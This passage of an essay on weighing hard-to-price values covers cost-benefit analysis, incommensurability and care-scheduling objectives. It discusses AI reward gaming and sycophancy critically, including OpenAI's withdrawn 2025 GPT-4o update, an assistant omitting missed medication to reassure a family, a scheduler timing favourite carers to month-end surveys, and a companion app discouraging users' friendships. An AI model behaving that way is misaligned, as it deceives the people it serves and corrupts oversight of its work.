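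The department also applied break-even analysis to the general public, not just the people directly affected. It calculated that, to break even, each American would have to value the existence of better access at between 2 and 7 cents a year for each requirement it tested. Posner and Sunstein call the method "far better than no analysis at all" but think the department should have tried to estimate the actual value. Sunstein ran the White House office that reviews regulations when both rules came out, so he is partly judging work he oversaw.

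### Description without a number

Agencies can also describe dignity in words without assigning it a dollar value. The prison rape analysis included victims' loss of dignity in its dollar total but described the public's commitment to dignity only in words. It linked prisoners' constitutional rights to the country's commitment to human dignity and called these values "paramount" among the benefits it did not quantify. Because the standards were already likely to break even, this description only strengthened the case for them.

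The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) gave more weight to benefits described in words when it proposed a rule on rear-view cameras in cars. Drivers who reverse into people kill an estimated 292 a year in the United States, and 44% of the dead are children under five. Rowell reports that NHTSA estimated the rule would cost $11.8 million or $19.7 million per life saved, depending on how heavily it discounted future benefits, but valued each life saved at $6.1 million. NHTSA then listed benefits that it said could not be expressed in money, including sparing people the special horror of killing their own child, and tentatively concluded that the benefits justified the costs.

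Rowell objects that people plainly would pay to prevent such deaths. NHTSA cited a study in which people valued preventing a child's death at $12 million to $15 million and an adult's at $6 million to $10 million. If 44% of the lives saved were children's, the average would be between $8.6 million and $12.2 million. The top of that range is just above the lower cost estimate, so including a partial valuation could have changed the result, and omitting it made the rule look much worse than it was.

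Rowell argues that once an agency has counted everything people would pay, any value that remains cannot justify more spending within a money analysis. In Rowell's example, a family would pay at most $25 to enter a child in a science fair. If the fee is $50, the family should stay home, however much time the parents would also have been happy to give. This follows because the $25 is defined as the most the family would pay, all things considered. It does not show that government should decide everything by a money analysis, and Rowell does not claim that it does. Melissa Luttrell, another legal scholar, replies that no executive order requires a regulation to pass such a test, and that the research needed for better estimates may not be worth the delay in protection.

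### Is refusing a price the same as paying nothing?

Bayefsky, in *Dignity as a value in agency cost-benefit analysis*, thinks agencies should weigh dignity against monetary costs without putting a monetary value on it. One practical reason is that dignity is so bound up with safety, liberty and equality that surveys cannot isolate what people would pay for it. For example, the 5 cents in the toilet analysis covers safety and independence as well as avoided humiliation.

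The second reason is closer to Kant. A sale presents the price as equal to the thing sold, so nothing more is owed. But an official who decides that protecting dignity would cost too much should recognise that something of value is still lost. Bayefsky argues that even a price that is neither too high nor too low gets dignity wrong, because it assigns the wrong kind of value. Against Rowell, she says that people who refuse to monetize a good are refusing to think of it in terms of money, which is different from saying they would spend $0 on it. Rowell partly agrees, allowing in a footnote that dignity may be one of the few goods that would lose their value if exchanged for money.

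Rowell and Bayefsky use "monetize" differently. Rowell wants to know how much an agency should spend, and for that purpose refusing to name a figure does act like a zero in the total, as critics of EPA's 2026 decision also pointed out. Bayefsky wants the decision to express what dignity is. An official who says that privacy is worth the $10 million a rule costs has revealed that it is worth at least $10 million to the government, whether or not anyone calls that a price. Bayefsky acknowledges this objection and answers that it matters what officials say they are doing. That answer has more force for a public body that must explain itself to prisoners or disabled people than for an objective function, where a weight has the same effect whatever its designer calls it.

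Her third reason applies better to AI objectives. Once a figure for dignity exists, officials will tend to use it in other settings, though an indignity in a prison may have little in common with one in a medical records office. An AI system likewise always applies a weight in its objective wherever the attribute appears.

Courts provide a counterexample, since juries award money for injuries that nobody would call equivalent to money. Bayefsky replies that damages have other purposes, such as deterring future wrongdoers. If she is right, the prison rape analysis also relied on a doubtful measure when it used jury awards to estimate what a harm is worth. An early study of this kind avoided part of the problem by excluding punitive damages.

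### Measuring other people's concern

Posner and Sunstein defend willingness to pay on different grounds. A person who cares about dolphins is worse off when dolphins suffer, and the amount that person would pay to protect them is the best available measure of the loss. They argue that an agency that ignores such losses gives them a value of zero, and may be acting arbitrarily under US administrative law. Their best argument is that describing a moral harm in words doesn't help an agency decide how strict a rule should be. A regulation to reveal which companies buy minerals that finance atrocities was expected to cost about $5 billion. If a slightly more effective version had cost $50 billion, a paragraph about the evil of atrocities would not have helped the regulator choose between them.

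The method measures John's welfare, but Posner and Sunstein say the law exists to protect dolphins, not John. Similarly, what strangers would pay to spare a wheelchair user humiliation measures a benefit to the strangers. That benefit belongs in a complete account, but it does not measure her dignity, so Bayefsky could accept the figure and still say that dignity has no price. Asking victims what they would pay also has problems. Posner and Sunstein doubt that what prisoners would pay to avoid a risk of rape captures how bad it is, and they note more generally that a dollar means less to the rich than to the poor.

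Cost-benefit analysis also requires deciding which moral commitments count. People might pay to stop same-sex marriages or to preserve segregation. Posner and Sunstein would exclude commitments that the Constitution or a statute rules out, and would ignore willingness to pay that is based on factual mistakes, such as a false belief that genetically modified food is poisonous. These exclusions are sensible, but they come from law and morality rather than from willingness to pay, so someone has to make a moral judgment before counting what people would pay.

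Posner, in a blog post on Bayefsky's article (*Dignity as a Value in Cost-Benefit Analysis by Rachel Bayefsky*), suspects that dignity can be monetized "at least sometimes". He worries that an unpriced benefit could justify any rule. For example, pollution puts people in hospital, where they undergo undignified procedures, so an agency could invoke dignity to defend any limit on pollution, however expensive. Break-even analysis partly answers this worry because the agency must state how much avoiding the indignity would have to be worth to justify the rule. If the answer were $5 million per undignified procedure, the agency would find it difficult to defend the claim in public.

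### A break-even line for the care plans

A designer can use the same method to choose between the two home-care plans before settling on weights. Let each daily task be worth 1 point, each carer avoided c points, and each percentage point of private, consensual care d points. Plan B has three fewer tasks than Plan A, five fewer carers and 15 more percentage points of such care, so it scores higher when:

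5c + 15d > 3

If the client's family is sure that the improvement in private care alone is worth more than three tasks, then 15d is greater than 3 and Plan B is better even if continuity is worth nothing. If they are less sure, minimum values may be enough. For example, if they think c is at least 0.3 and d at least 0.12, the left-hand side is at least 1.5 + 1.8 = 3.3, and Plan B is still better. If the lowest plausible values are 0.2 and 0.1, the left-hand side could be as low as 2.5, and the family has to think harder or get more information.

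Knowing which side of the break-even line the weights fall on is enough when there is one decision to make, the options are fixed, and every plausible pair of weights gives the same answer. The toilet rooms with outward-opening doors met these conditions. The 5 cents was the least that avoiding humiliation would have to be worth for that standard to break even, not an estimate of what it is worth. If a designer had used 5 cents as a weight in an AI system's objective, the system would have rejected the standard for inward-opening doors, which needed $2.20 to break even.

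A scheduler makes thousands of choices, and a pair of weights that gets one right can get the next badly wrong. With c = 0.7 and d = 0, Plan B beats Plan A by 3.5 to 3, as the family wanted. But these weights give privacy no value, so if another client's two plans use the same number of carers, the system will give up all private care for one extra task. An agent that searches for high-scoring plans is also likely to find options that nobody thought to compare.

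Further judgments rule out such weights, because each comparison between two plans adds another line. Suppose the family also says that one extra task is worth a fall of four percentage points in private care, so 4d is less than 1, and that having two fewer carers a month is not worth giving up a task, so 2c is less than 1. Then c is below 0.5, and the original line requires d to be more than (3 − 2.5) ÷ 15, or about 0.033. Together, the three judgments imply that one task is worth between 4 and 30 percentage points of private care. This range is still wide, but it rules out giving private care zero weight, and the designer can narrow it by asking about the kinds of choice the scheduler will face most often.

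Sometimes no weights will satisfy every judgment. If the family added that one task was worth a fall of 40 percentage points, d would have to be both below 0.025 and above 0.033. They may have made a mistake, or they may think that a percentage point matters more when private care is already rare, a view that no weighted sum can represent.

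## Trust and relationships, which trading can damage

A family can compare private care with completed tasks without making the care less private, but comparing a friendship with something else may damage it. If a carer told a client how much extra pay would persuade her to stop visiting, the client might conclude that they had never really been friends, even if nobody offered the money.

### Refusing a price as part of friendship

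In an example from Joseph Raz, someone offers a married person a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz thinks companionship is neither better than money, nor worse, nor equally good, and that believing this is "itself a qualification for having certain relations". In his view, someone who would name a price is incapable of that kind of companionship, but has not miscalculated. Raz rejects the explanation that companionship is worth more than money because it would imply that anyone who gives up companionship for money acts against reason. He thinks such people may simply have chosen another kind of life, possibly a fulfilling one.

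Applied to friendship, the argument runs:

1. Being someone's friend requires refusing to treat the friendship as something to exchange for money.
2. A person who would end the friendship for a large enough payment does treat it that way.
3. So that person is not fully a friend.

People often trade time with friends for income, which is an obvious objection to the first premise. Someone who works on Saturdays for £20 an hour, and would otherwise spend the day with friends, seems to value the last hour of their company at no more than £20. We can answer this objection with Raz's idea of symbolic significance. By convention, accepting money to stay away from a friend expresses the judgment that the friendship has a price, but working overtime does not, even though both may take away the same number of hours together. A designer who used overtime to estimate the value of friendship would therefore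 find only the price of an hour of company.

The answer makes the argument depend on convention. Chang objects that whether companionship and money can be ranked then varies with the social practices a person takes part in. This is a problem for a general theory of value, but it matters less for a care agency, whose clients mostly share the convention. The convention may also explain some refusals in surveys. A daughter who will not name a price, like a respondent who votes no in protest, may be doing what she thinks the relationship requires.

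The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that goods differ in how people should value them, not only in how much. On her account, calling something good roughly means that it is rational to value it, and different goods call for different attitudes. A comparison of their overall worth is true or false only if it serves some practical purpose. Ranking every work of art would serve none, and people can choose how to spend a free Sunday afternoon by following their mood. In Anderson's hardest example, someone can save their dying mother only by giving up a friendship. She thinks that person should ask what they owe to their mother and to their friend, rather than which of the two is worth more.

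Chang replies that people sometimes do need the comparisons Anderson calls pointless, that mood is the right basis for only a few choices, and that two goods can be comparable without having a property in common. Comparisons are hard to avoid in home care, where a scheduler has to choose a plan every morning. Anderson's example is still useful to the scheduler's designer, because an obligation can settle a choice that a comparison of worth cannot. If the agency has promised a client a familiar carer when she comes home from hospital, it owes her that visit even if another rota scores slightly higher.

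People seem to handle such choices differently from ordinary purchases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments in which the psychologists Jane Beattie and Sema Barlas asked people to choose between commodities, stand-ins for commodities such as money, and "noncommodities" such as friendship. People found choices between noncommodities and money the easiest, and they tended to choose the noncommodity. Beattie and Barlas conclude that people were following a rule instead of calculating a trade-off. A reward model can't learn an exchange rate from choices made by such a rule, because they don't contain one. If every judge picks the friendship over every sum offered, widening the gap between the two scores always improves the Bradley-Terry formula's fit to the data, so the size of the final gap depends on technical training settings.

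### A fine for late parents

Psychological and economic experiments have tested whether putting a price on something changes how people treat it. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock. If a parent was late, a teacher had to wait. After four weeks of observation, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. They dropped the fine twelve weeks later without explanation. The other four centres never had one. These are the average numbers of late pick-ups per centre per week:

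| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high for the four weeks after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations. Parents may at first have seen the teacher's waiting as a kindness they should not exploit, then come to see it as a service they could buy once it had a price, and kept using it for free after the fine ended. Alternatively, parents may have feared that the centre might exclude their child if they were late too often. The fine gave them reason to believe that the worst penalty was 10 shekels, and they still believed this after it was removed.

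Only the first explanation involves damage to a relationship. In the second, parents learned that the manager was lenient. Gneezy and Rustichini say they cannot tell from their data which is right, but they mention another experiment of theirs that gives the first some support. People paid a flat fee to answer 50 intelligence-test questions did worse if they could also earn a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer. They had no penalty to learn about, so the tiny payment itself seems to have changed how they saw the task.

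*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) recorded each family's lateness at ten centres over 18 weeks. Lateness again rose under the fine, and this time it rose significantly further when the fine ended. The increase was largest among families that had been late most often.

Fines do not always backfire. In January 2013 the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began to fine parents who were late to collect children from its 32 after-school centres. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) found that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013. The town had first consulted parents and stressed the trouble that lateness caused the staff. Its fines rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and it could exclude a child as a last resort. Because the town introduced all of this together, nobody can tell which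 part mattered. The threat of exclusion would have stopped parents from thinking that a fine was the worst that could happen, and the appeal on behalf of the staff may have kept them thinking of punctuality as consideration for others.

Everyone in these studies knew about the payment. A weight in a scheduler's objective is different because nobody pays it and most clients never see it. The day-care results give an agency reason to be cautious about charging families when they keep a carer late, or paying carers for friendly conversations, but they are much weaker evidence against giving continuity a weight.

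### Outrage at the comparison itself

People can also object to a trade even if nobody carries it out. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) call a choice a "taboo trade-off" if it weighs money or another everyday good against something a community treats as sacred, such as life, love or justice. They asked politically active students about five routine purchases, including food and legal advice, and nine taboo ones, including votes, body parts and the right to adopt an orphan. The students' outrage averaged 2.68 for the routine purchases and 4.48 for the taboo ones, on an index built from seven-point scales.

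Another experiment tested whether merely thinking about such a trade offends people. Its 228 participants read about Robert, a hospital director. In one version, Robert could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other needs, such as equipment and doctors' salaries. In the other, he had one liver and had to choose which of two dying boys would get it. Some participants read that Robert decided quickly and easily, and others read that he took a long time and thought hard about it.

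When Robert had to choose between two boys, long thought reduced outrage from 4.37 to 3.18. When he had to choose between Johnny and $1 million, long thought increased it. Even if he saved Johnny, outrage averaged 3.43 after a long deliberation and 1.51 after a quick decision. Tetlock and colleagues summarise this idea as "to compare is to destroy" and trace it to Raz, whose theory would explain why hesitation counts against Robert. A person who has to think hard about whether a child is worth $1 million has already treated the child's life as having a price.

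The experiments measured condemnation, though, and observers can condemn a comparison that does no damage to the things compared. The results also depend on how the researchers described the choice. New equipment might save other children, so a participant who pictured those children would have faced something closer to the choice between two boys. The reaction also isn't universal, since the 12 libertarians among the students were scarcely annoyed by the taboo purchases. Tetlock and colleagues add that people's actual choices may contradict their claim that a value is infinitely important.

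For an AI system, the results matter mainly for how it explains its decisions. A client who reads that the system gave her friendship with her carer 2.5 points and some extra tasks 3 may be offended, even if the system keeps the carer. Hiding the calculation would avoid the offence, but if she found out, she would have good reason to distrust the agency.

### Trust as a means and an end

Trust is useful and also worth having for its own sake. A client who trusts her carer will admit that she fell in the night, which helps the carer prevent the next fall. Trusting the person who washes her is also part of living well, even when it leads to nothing else. Trust takes months of kept promises to build, so an objective that scores each week separately will hardly register it.

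Developers cannot observe trust directly, so they usually rely on approval ratings, return visits or how confident people say they feel. All of these can rise while a system becomes less trustworthy. Suppose an AI assistant writes a daily report for a family about a relative's care. If the assistant stops mentioning missed medication, the reports become more reassuring, and the family may rate them more highly, ask fewer questions and trust the assistant more, even though it no longer deserves their trust.

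Training on human judgments can cause this kind of failure by treating a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. In the second case, an assistant that assumes she enjoys them will cook more vegetables when it should look for healthier ice cream.

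The standard way of learning a reward from comparisons can lead to this mistake. It assumes that people judge a sequence of events only by the rewards within it, but people also consider where it leads. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps this way, then with unlimited data the learned reward for a situation equals its value (all the reward a person expects to follow from it) plus a constant. With longer sequences, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

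A small example shows how much harm a slight confusion can do. A system moves between three situations. The ordinary one earns 0, the means earns −1, and the end earns a large reward, M. The system has to pass through the means to reach the end, and afterwards it returns to the ordinary situation, where each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability, ε. It can also stay at the means indefinitely.

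Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. A full round then takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the ordinary situation, and earns 100 − 1 = 99 points, or about 0.97 a step. Staying at the means earns −1 a step, the worst result possible. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the means 1 point instead of −1. Under this learned reward, a full round earns 101 points, or about 0.99 a step, while staying at the means earns 1 a step. The system therefore stays at the means forever, although its learned reward for the end is a hundred times as large as its learned reward for the means.

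This can happen when the end is rare and the means is easy to repeat. In an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a system had to climb a ladder to reach a key. Its learned reward favoured the top of the ladder, so it stopped there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute at first, then for longer. If the AI therapist earns reward for each short success and nothing once the patient has recovered, it gets the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely.

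Trust may fit the pattern, because reassurance is easy to repeat and the moments when trust matters most, such as when a client decides whether to admit a fall, are rare. However, the proof of severe harm covers only the three-situation example, and Marklund and colleagues expect real learned rewards to depart from their exact definition of the error. Trust is also partly valuable for its own sake, so rewarding it is not simply a mistake, though rewarding reassurance as if it were trust would be.

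### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals with different weights, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

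OpenAI did not publish the weights, but invented figures can show how this might happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, while users' ratings favour the flattering one by 0.8. If the ratings have a weight of 0.2, they give the flattering answer 0.16 points and the frank answer still scores higher overall, but at a weight of 0.5 they give it 0.4 points and it overtakes the frank one, even though the designers may never have intended to value frankness less.

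Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' response. The user trial could not correct for the new reward signal, since both measured whether users were pleased.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company then started adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned an early trial phase for users who want to give feedback before a launch. The most important change for values that are hard to measure was its commitment to block a release over problems such as deception or personality, even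 when the metrics look good and the only evidence is a tester's judgment.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should penalise flattery that users come to resent, but not flattery they continue to enjoy. Someone could be satisfied for years with a model that never questions their worst decisions. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment, and because it had changed several things at once, it is unclear from this episode how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs ratings.

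### Advice about other people's relationships

AI systems can also affect users' relationships with one another. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used 5,728 real dilemmas from an existing dataset of Reddit posts. They came from four forums, which covered careers, friendship, men's advice and women's advice. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option, such as stability or fulfilment, and the researchers grouped the 2,288 values under four headings: Exploration and Growth, Achievement and Impact, Security and Stability, and Benevolence and Connection. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash then each had to pick one option in every dilemma, without explaining why.

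Chen and colleagues averaged each value's win rates against the other three. Benevolence and Connection had the lowest average in all three models. Its win rate was lower than that of Exploration and Growth by 12.5 percentage points for GPT-4o, 15.9 for DeepSeek and 19.9 for Gemini, though Exploration and Growth was not reliably ahead of Achievement and Impact. About 92.5% of the choices stayed the same when the researchers reversed the order of the options. The gap between growth and connection was smallest on the women's forum, at 7 to 13 points, and largest on the friendship forum, where it exceeded 32 points for every model. The friendship forum supplied fewer than 500 of the dilemmas, so its figures are less certain.

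A value's win rate depends on which options it competes against, so it doesn't measure how much of one value a model would give up for another. People rarely ask strangers whether to keep a friend who treats them well. If many posts on the friendship forum ask whether to forgive someone who has lied repeatedly, a sensible adviser will often recommend against it, and connection will lose. Chen and colleagues did not compare the models' choices with people's, so they have not shown that the models give relationships less weight than a human adviser would. They acknowledge that an option can serve several values at once and that models may behave differently when they do not have to choose. For example, in an ordinary conversation, a model could suggest taking the job in another city and visiting every month.

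The result is consistent with the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, in which people who discussed a dilemma with a model shifted towards personal aims. If the tendency is real, it matters partly because the models share it. A woman who asks three friends whether to leave her town for a job will probably hear different opinions, but she might hear less variety from three models.

### Weighing a relationship or trading on it

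Raz's argument applies to the people in a relationship. A manager who draws up a rota is not the client's friend, so she does not betray anyone by weighing the client's friendship with a carer against another client's need for a visit. The same is true of a scheduling system that gives weight to keeping a client with the same carer. Leaving the friendship out of the objective would protect it less, because the system would then separate the client and carer for any gain, however small.

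The scheduler would treat the client differently if it used her friendship with a carer to get something else from her. Suppose its reward includes satisfaction scores, and the agency surveys clients in the last week of each month. The scheduler could learn to send her favourite carer that week and strangers in the other three. It would still take account of the friendship, but only to raise her score, and she would see less of her friend.

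A system sold as a companion is a party to the relationship, so Raz's condition applies to it, or at least to the company that offers it as a friend. If the system is rewarded for the time a user spends talking to it, a lonely user who makes friends elsewhere lowers its reward, much as a recovered patient does for the AI therapist. The system would then gain by discouraging those friendships. Adding a weight for the user's wellbeing would reduce this incentive, but a large enough gain in talking time could still outweigh the harm to the user. To remove the incentive, the company has to stop rewarding talking time.

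## Incommensurable values and incomparable options

Joseph Raz calls two options incommensurable when no ranking holds between them, not even equality. Chang reserves the word for values that have no common unit of measurement. Other philosophers use it loosely for any difficulty in comparing things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommended Chang's usage in 2021, then switched to Raz's in a later revision.

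This disagreement about words can hide a real distinction between unranked and incomparable options. Two options are unranked if neither is better and they are not equally good, whatever the explanation. They are incomparable only if no positive comparison holds between them in the respect that matters. "Better than" is a positive comparison because it describes how two things stand to each other, while "not better than" only rules out one possibility.

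### Ranking options that share no unit

Justice and mercy may have no common unit of measurement, but Chang finds some instances of them easy to rank. A state's policy of proportional punishment does more for its political legitimacy than a traffic warden's decision to let one driver off a parking ticket, because the policy is a major instance of justice and the warden's decision is a minor instance of mercy. Chang expects that for other pairs of values too, even those nobody can rank in the abstract, some striking instance of one will be comparable with some trivial instance of the other.

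Similarly, if one care plan gives a client full privacy and another gives her none but adds one extra dusting a year, her family can rank them immediately, whether or not privacy and dusting can be measured in the same unit.

People can also tell large differences from small ones without a unit. Chang, in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, compares achieving a lifetime goal with enjoying a gourmet meal. The achievement does far more to make a life go well, but it is hard to believe that it is 6.4 times as good or 9.23 units better. Whether a unit exists can also depend on what is being measured. Someone who can save either their own child or two strangers knows that the second option saves twice as many lives, but there may be no unit for how good each option would be.

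### A slightly better legal career

Raz's example of the lawyer and the clarinettist supplies the best-known argument that some options are unranked. Someone who finds that neither career seems better might conclude that the two are equally good. To test this, suppose the legal career came with an extra £500 a year. If the careers had been exactly equal, the money would make the legal one better, just as a gram tips a balanced pair of scales. But most people who were torn before would still be torn. Set out in steps, the argument is:

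1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical career.
2. The legal career with an extra £500 a year is better than the legal career without it.
3. The legal career with the extra £500 is still not better than the musical career.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other.
5. So the original careers are not equally good, and since neither is better, they are unranked.

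Chang named this the small-improvement argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R. Duncan Luce published a version about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

A designer can also use the argument as a test when care managers split evenly between Plan A, with 12 tasks a day, and Plan B. The designer raises Plan A to 13 tasks and asks again. Managers who had thought the plans equally good should now nearly all choose Plan A, whereas those who could not rank them may still split roughly in half. A group made up of firm supporters of each plan would also stay split, so the designer needs to ask how sure people are too. No scalar objective can match the judgments of a manager who cannot rank either version of Plan A against Plan B, because even if it scores the original plans equally, it must score the improved Plan A above Plan B.

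The designer can also ask how large an improvement would settle the choice. If two extra tasks are enough, the plans were close. Grant (2014), in *Judging Without Scales*, a thesis about how judges reason, argues that even a large improvement to one option may not make it the only correct choice.

The argument depends mainly on steps 1 and 3, which are based on how the careers seem to someone thinking about them. Philosophers have four main explanations of why the careers seem this way, and some of these imply that the appearance is misleading.

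### Ignorance and vagueness

One career may be better without the chooser knowing it. Nobody can foresee forty years of working life, and £500 is small beside that uncertainty, so someone who simply didn't know which career was better would still be torn after the raise. Ignorance explains career choices rather well, but it is a less convincing explanation when there is little left to find out. A client who has lived for two months under each care plan may still be unable to rank them or to say what further fact would help. Someone who still insists that one plan must be better needs another reason. Some philosophers argue from the logic of comparison that, for any two things and any comparative, one of the things must be at least as tall, as heavy or as good as the other. If they are right, a ranking always exists, though their argument doesn't provide a way to find it.

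Vagueness is another explanation. Some men are clearly bald, some are clearly not, and for some it is neither true nor false that they are bald, even after someone has counted every hair. "Better" may be vague in the same way. If the two careers are a borderline case, it is neither true nor false that the legal one is better, whereas if they are incomparable, it is false.

The philosopher John Broome argues that vagueness explains all the supposed cases of incomparability. He compares one musical career with a series of imagined legal careers, ordered from worst to best. The musical career is better than the legal careers at the bottom and worse than those at the top, but those in a zone between seem neither better nor worse than it. His argument relies on what he calls the collapsing principle: if it is false that y is better than x, but not false that x is better than y, then x is better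 than y. He defends it by comparing goodness to weight, where the slightest tip of the scales makes one object heavier.

Suppose that for some legal careers in the zone, it is false that they are better than the musical career and false that it is better than they are. Because "better" is vague, no exact salary should mark the top of the zone, so there should be borderline legal careers just above it. It is false that the musical career is better than these, and neither true nor false that they are better than it. But by the collapsing principle, these two facts make these legal careers better than the musical career. They are therefore not borderline, and the zone has an exact edge, which contradicts the vagueness of "better". Broome concludes that the zone contains only vague comparisons.

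Chang replies that the image of the scales works for weight because weight has units. If no unit measures how good a career is, a slight asymmetry in what we can truly say about two careers need not make one of them better. Other philosophers have published counterexamples to the collapsing principle, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these weaken Broome's case.

A simpler argument for vagueness doesn't need the principle. Everyone already accepts that words like "better" have borderline cases, so if these explain why people are torn, we don't need to believe in anything more mysterious. Broome adds that the vague zone can be wide and matter a great deal. This explanation fits the care plans well, because nobody has fixed exactly what "better overall for the client" covers. Her family could make the phrase more precise, for example by agreeing to count only her comfort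 over the next year. One plan might then come out ahead, but partly because of what the family had decided to count.

### Incomparability or a fourth relation

Raz accepts that some comparisons are vague but thinks that others fail. In the career case, he thinks there is no fact about which career is better, and they are not equal either. Chang agrees that the careers are unranked but denies that this makes them incomparable. That follows only if "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways two things can compare. She asks us to imagine someone who recognises only "better" and "worse". Given two identical bowls of ice cream, this person finds neither tastier and declares them incomparable. They have overlooked equality, and Chang suspects that the rest of us have overlooked a fourth relation, which she calls parity.

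Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal, yet comparing them does not seem hopeless. She supports this impression with the chaining argument:

1. Mozart is more creative than some very bad sculptor, so he and that sculptor are comparable.
2. A chain of sculptors leads from the bad one up to Michelangelo, with only a small difference in one respect between each sculptor and the next.
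3. When two things are very different, a small change to one of them in a single respect cannot make them incomparable if they were comparable before.
4. So Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the chain, including Michelangelo.

If the small-improvement argument also shows that Mozart and Michelangelo are neither better, worse nor equal, then they must compare in some other way.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the chaining argument resembles the ancient paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but someone who accepts this for every grain will end up calling a single grain a heap. Step 3 may be tempting for the same bad reason if "comparable" is vague, as "heap" is. Chang foresaw this objection and argued that "comparable" is not vague, but Elson replies that her defence covers only one of the two ways vagueness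 could undermine the argument.

Chang's argument has a problem even if "comparable" is precise. Anyone who believes in incomparability can then say that it begins at an exact point in the chain, however odd that sounds, and Chang merely denies this in step 3. She also has to accept a similar change, because Mozart is more creative than the sculptors at the bottom of the chain and on a par with Michelangelo, so small differences must turn "better" into "on a par" somewhere along it. She can answer that losing all comparability would be a more drastic change, which is plausible but not a proof.

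Two other proposals make parity less mysterious. Wlodek Rabinowicz suggests that two things are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. If Plan A and Plan B are on a par, one daughter may prefer Plan A for her mother and another may prefer Plan B without either making a mistake. Derek Parfit thought that options like the two careers could be "imprecisely" equal, and that the imprecision would remain even for someone who knew all the facts and had no vague concepts. Chang argues that this is not really a form of equality, and that Parfit should have accepted parity as a separate relation.

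Under all four explanations, a person may stay torn between the two careers after a small improvement to one, so thinking harder about the careers won't tell us which explanation is right. But the remedies differ. A person who is ignorant needs facts, and a person facing a vague comparison can make it more precise. If the careers are incomparable or on a par, neither remedy is guaranteed to produce a ranking.

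### Goods that always win

A parent who would refuse any sum of money for a child ranks the child above money. James Griffin calls this trumping, where any amount of one value, however small, is worth more than any amount of the other, however large. He also describes a weaker form, in which enough of one value outranks any amount of the other. Some philosophers count both as kinds of incommensurability, although the options can still be ranked in both cases.

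Refusal to trade is weak evidence of incomparability. Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, argues that the best candidates for goods that are incomparable by nature are instead "emphatic" comparisons between a higher good and a lower one. On this view, friendship is a higher good than money, though Raz rejects this explanation for companionship.

Reversing the starting point can help show whether someone refuses a trade because they rank one option higher or because the options are unranked. A parent who would not give up their child for £1 million would hand over £1 million to ransom the child, which suggests that they rank the child above the money. But a lawyer may refuse to become a musician, while an otherwise similar musician refuses to become a lawyer. Refusals in both directions suggest that the options are unranked, or that people dislike change. Both questions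 have to be about the same good, because someone who would never give up a friend for money has no reason to pay a fortune to meet a new one.

Regret is also a poor guide to whether options are incomparable. In an example from Griffin, someone who clearly prefers vanilla ice cream chooses two scoops of it over one of chocolate, and may still feel that they have missed something irreplaceable. The same is true of far graver choices. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi concentration camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will die. Her anguish does not show that the children's lives are incomparable, because the two deaths may be equally bad.

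A value that always wins conflicts with expected utility theory because it violates the continuity condition, not completeness. Gustafsson (2022) points out in *Money-Pump Arguments* that someone with such a preference would pay a fixed amount to remove a risk however close to zero it already was. Few parents live this way, just as few people would refuse to cross a street for ten dollars because of the risk, so parents' refusal to put a price on their child's safety may be a response to a taboo more than a rule they follow in every decision. A designer who takes the refusal literally should give the child's safety priority over money instead of treating the two as unranked.

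### Trading down one step at a time

Even if people do have unranked options, it may be irrational to have them. The main argument for this is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone paying for what they could have kept for free.

Suppose a lawyer earns £60,000 a year and cannot rank this career against one as a clarinettist on £40,000. Someone offers her the musical career, and she accepts because it is no worse than what she has. Later, someone offers her a legal career just like her old one but on £59,000. She may well be unable to rank this against the musical career either, so she accepts again. She is back in law on £1,000 a year less, although neither trade was for something worse than what she had at the time. She would now pay a small fee to get her old job back, and the trades could start again.

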